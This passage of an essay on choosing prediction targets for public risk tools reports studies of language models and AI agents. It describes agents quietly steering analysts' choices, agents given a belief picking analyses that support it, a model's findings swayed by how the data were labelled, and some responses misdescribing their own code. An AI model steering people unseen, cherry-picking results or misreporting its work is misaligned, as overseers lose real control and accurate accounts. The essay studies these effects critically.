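The researchers wrote seven versions of each request, with different amounts of guidance, and sent each version to each model 30 times. They tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. The table gives the share of responses whose code estimated the outcome without help, with the older models first.

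| What the request contained | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the task and data | 0% / 23% | 0% / 2% | 20% / 78% |
| Also how help affects outcomes and how the agency will use the predictions | 51% / 100% | 57% / 99% | 51% / 99% |
| The exact target, the assumption behind it and the procedure | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% |

A plain description of the setting was enough for the newer models, even though it didn't spell out the target. This helps analysts who already know that past help distorts the records, but those who don't know will probably not think to mention it, and they most need the language model to get it right. The higher figures for employment may also overstate how well the models do, since Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned from the many published studies of that dataset.

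The explanations were sometimes better than the code. When the newer models got only the general description, 57 per cent of their child-welfare responses mentioned the problem but didn't fix it. Most of these responses warned that the code wouldn't estimate what the risk would be without help, so an agency would have found out only if it read the explanation. The older models' explanations were less reliable. When the request described the setting, about 8 per cent of their responses wrongly described the code as estimating the intended outcome.

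The test covers only part of choosing a target, because the researchers had already picked the recorded outcome, which in health care was cost. A language model could therefore score perfectly and still repeat the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the hospital's care programme. Nobody seems to have tested as carefully whether these models would question the proxy itself. One of OpenAI's models did decline to build the child-welfare tool 43 times. Zhang and Coston advise people to take such objections seriously, but not to count on getting them.

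Clear instructions also seem to reduce the influence of a model's expectations on its analysis. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model, GLM-5.2, analysed medical data about a harmful exposure. When the exposure was labelled a vaccine, the model found harm in only 12 per cent of runs, less often than when the same data were labelled as being about alcohol or an unnamed exposure. The figure rose to 28 per cent when the request stated which effect to estimate, and to 46 per cent when it also explained which variables came after the exposure.

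### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

An expert who checks an agent's work might catch an error like training on the wrong people, but there is no error to catch when two targets are both defensible. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of how experts make that kind of choice. Fifty professional analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advice programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand it or end it. The evaluation involved four choices, each between two reasonable options. A coin toss secretly determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue for that option honestly, and to switch if the data clearly favoured the other.

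One of the four choices was the outcome measure. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the options as crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost. Suppose a farm harvests 4 tonnes per hectare and spends $400. After taking the advice, it harvests 5 tonnes and spends $600. Its yield per hectare has risen by 25 per cent, but its yield per dollar has fallen by 17 per cent. Both figures are correct, so whether the programme looks worth expanding or ending depends on which measure is chosen.

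*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), the full paper on the trial, reports that analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Zhang and Coston put the figure for the outcome measure at 92 per cent. Chance would have given 50 per cent. If 86 per cent choose an option when the agent favours it and 14 per cent choose it when the agent favours the other, the agent's preference shifts the rate by 72 percentage points. So unless some analysts deliberately went against the agent, the coin decided about 72 per cent of the choices, and analysts would have made the other 28 per cent the same way whichever option the agent favoured.

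The agent's view on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect, which could have been due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin tosses for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. An official who makes the final decision but lets an agent choose the outcome measure may therefore have less control than it appears.

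The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and over half felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. They may often have had no view of their own. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that in 39 per cent of the choices the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even among analysts who had already taken a side when the agent disagreed, 60 per cent switched.

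The trial has clear limits. It used only one task, and the agent was instructed to favour one side. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A child welfare manager with twenty years' experience of cases might be much harder to sway about what counts as harm.

But agents have preferences even without such orders. KIberblick reports that, in a separate check, an agent with no assigned side made the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs. If fifty counties asked the same agent what to predict, most of them might well get the same answer, and so share a definition of danger that no legislature, agency or expert had chosen.

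People who already know what answer they want can also use agents to find support for it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents told to hold opposing beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, in fields from political science to biology. They explored different analyses and tended to select the ones that agreed with their assigned belief. Because trying many analyses with an agent takes little effort, a vendor could have one test dozens of targets and show the county only the one that makes its product look best.

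### Targets that arrive with the software

In many public agencies, the vendor has already chosen the target, so nobody at the agency makes that choice. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records from forty-two agencies, and most of the requests turned up no record of what problem the model was meant to solve. They explained that agencies had not created the records, had not insisted that contractors disclose more, or had treated the information as confidential. The lack of records is the hardest of these to remedy, because even a court that can overrule a claim of trade secrecy can't order an agency to release records it never created.

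A county has much more leverage over a tool's target before it signs a contract than afterwards. Before signing, it can ask the vendor why the tool predicts any arrest, request results for violent arrests, or decline to buy. But Nari Johnson and colleagues, who interviewed employees of seven American cities, found that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional procurement process. A department may get a tool for free, for example, or pay so little that it doesn't need to invite bids.

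A rule that applies only to large contracts would miss some of the tools that matter, because a free risk score can lead to someone being jailed just as easily as an expensive one. A county would do better to require an explanation of the target whenever it starts using a score to make decisions about people.

### Reasons, comments and assessments

Mulligan and Bamberger draw their remedies from the same body of law as their tests for what counts as policy. An agency should be able to show that it knew it was making a choice, considered the alternatives and had reasons. For a bail tool, a county might need only a few pages to name the construct and the candidate targets, describe what each record misses, count how many people would change places if the target changed, and explain its decision.

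Publishing a record of why a target was chosen is probably the easiest remedy, because a careful developer would do most of the work anyway. It mainly lets people who read the record later, such as judges, journalists and defence lawyers, challenge the choice. The Justice Department came close to this when it explained why PATTERN counts arrests and not convictions. Some of its reasons were weak, but outsiders could see that only because the department had published them. Critics of COMPAS have nothing similar to check, since Eaglin found no explanation of its target.

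The reasons people write down after a decision may not be the ones they acted on. Many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial gave sound arguments for their choices without mentioning the agent that had supplied them. A useful record would therefore start before the work does, with what the agency itself wants to predict. It would also list the targets the agency rejected and say who, or what, proposed each one. KIberblick recommends that companies keep a similar note of which alternatives came from the agent and which staff examined themselves.

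Public comment lets outsiders give their views before an agency decides. It takes months, and organised groups use it far more than people awaiting trial do. PATTERN is again the best example, although the Department invited comments only after it had published the tool. The Department refused a request to count convictions instead of arrests. The Bureau of Prisons began work on a measure of reconviction four years later, but there is no direct evidence that the comments influenced it. People could object to the definition because the Department had said plainly that it counted arrests, which they couldn't have done if it had described the target only as "risk of recidivism".

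In an impact assessment, an agency tries to work out who a system might harm before using it. Canada has required its federal departments to complete and publish one for automated decision systems since 2020. Consulting the people affected gives them a voice, but an official can also fill in the form alone. The assessment will reveal a bad target only if the agency compares the predictions with something other than the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the spending model.

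Mulligan and Bamberger also call for contestable design, meaning systems that let their users see and question the choices built into them. A judge's screen could read "arrested within two years" instead of "high risk", and show how a defendant's rank would change if the tool predicted violence. The Public Safety Assessment partly does this by giving separate scores. Contestable design lets the judge, and a defence lawyer who sees the same screen, question the choice of target. But it takes time and makes decisions somewhat less consistent, because a judge who can choose between scores can choose the one that supports a decision already made.

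The same idea could apply to the agents that help build models. According to KIberblick, the researchers who ran Anthropic's trial suggest that an agent could make the best case for every option, or ask for the expert's view before giving its own. Neither would take much effort, but the trial did not test whether they work, and an expert with no opinion about the target might still accept whichever argument came first.

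### Putting the definition into law

A legislature can go further and define the outcome in statute, as Illinois did with wilful flight. Voters then have a say through their representatives, and neither a vendor nor an agency can quietly substitute a different outcome. The main drawbacks are delay and rigidity. If police change how they record assaults, an agency can revise its labels within months, but a statute may stay unchanged for years. Legislators may also define an outcome that isn't in any existing records.

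Legislators can avoid much of this by defining the construct and letting the agency choose the proxy. A statute might say that only the risk of violence before trial justifies detention. The agency would then decide whether arrests, charges or convictions for violence best measure that risk, and could revise that choice as the evidence improved. The First Step Act required an assessment of recidivism risk but did not define recidivism.

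The European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk many systems used in hiring, public benefits and policing, including some that assess a person's risk of offending. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent, and an annex requires them to describe what the system is designed to optimise. A company that trains a model on arrests would have to state that it is using arrests to represent crime.

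That would be more than Eaglin could find for several American tools. It would mainly give a say to regulators, who can demand the file, and much less of one to the people being scored, who can't. Developers bear the cost and will presumably pass some of it on to their customers. The Act also requires them to examine their data for bias, but doesn't expressly require them to try a different target.

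It is too early to say how well this works. Under the Act, these duties were originally to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Regulators so far have hardly any experience of reading a developer's assumptions and rejecting them.

### What to leave to the experts

There is a serious case for letting experts choose the target. Much of what makes a target good or bad is something only experts would recognise. Few legislators would guess that a model trained to predict arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants will commit drug offences and understate the risk that they will commit assault. People at a public hearing might well demand a correction that made the scores worse. Elected officials also face pressure after a notorious crime, and might widen the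 definition of danger within a week and never narrow it again. An expert body could revise the target calmly as evidence came in.

Medicine has done something like this for years. Drug companies often can't wait to see whether a cancer drug makes people live longer, so they measure something that shows up sooner, such as whether tumours shrink. The US Food and Drug Administration decides which of these stand-ins, known as surrogate endpoints, it will accept, and publishes a list. When it grants a drug early approval based on this kind of evidence, it can require the company to run further trials to confirm that patients benefit.

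This supports leaving the choice to experts only under conditions like the agency's. Its experts work for the public, and the companies whose products they judge don't make the final decision. Anyone can read which stand-ins the experts accept, and someone later compares the stand-in with the outcome that matters. None of these conditions held at CarCorp, and they usually don't hold for a vendor that sells a county a ready-made score.

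The comparison also depends on agreement about the goal. Nearly everyone wants cancer patients to live longer and feel better, so the main question is whether tumour size is a good guide to those outcomes. People disagree more about whether shoplifting should count as danger. A statistician can estimate how many assaults a tool would miss if it ignored shoplifting arrests, but has no special authority on whether to jail someone to prevent a theft.

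For a bail tool, it seems best for the legislature to say which harms can justify detention, and for a public agency to choose the recorded outcome and publish its reasons. Experts would tell both of them what each possible outcome fails to capture and which defendants would rank higher or lower in risk if it were chosen. The experts could use AI agents to fit the candidate models, as long as the agency had first written down what it wanted. This wouldn't guarantee a good target, because legislators can be harsh and an agency can give poor reasons. But a defendant's lawyer would know which body made each decision and what reasons to challenge.

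Small counties can't do this on their own, because many have no statistician and a vendor with hundreds of customers has little reason to rebuild its model for one of them. A state could do the work once for all its counties and bargain with vendors on their behalf. It would still have to check how often police make arrests in each place, because a single target for all of Tennessee would mean something different in Memphis than in Nashville.
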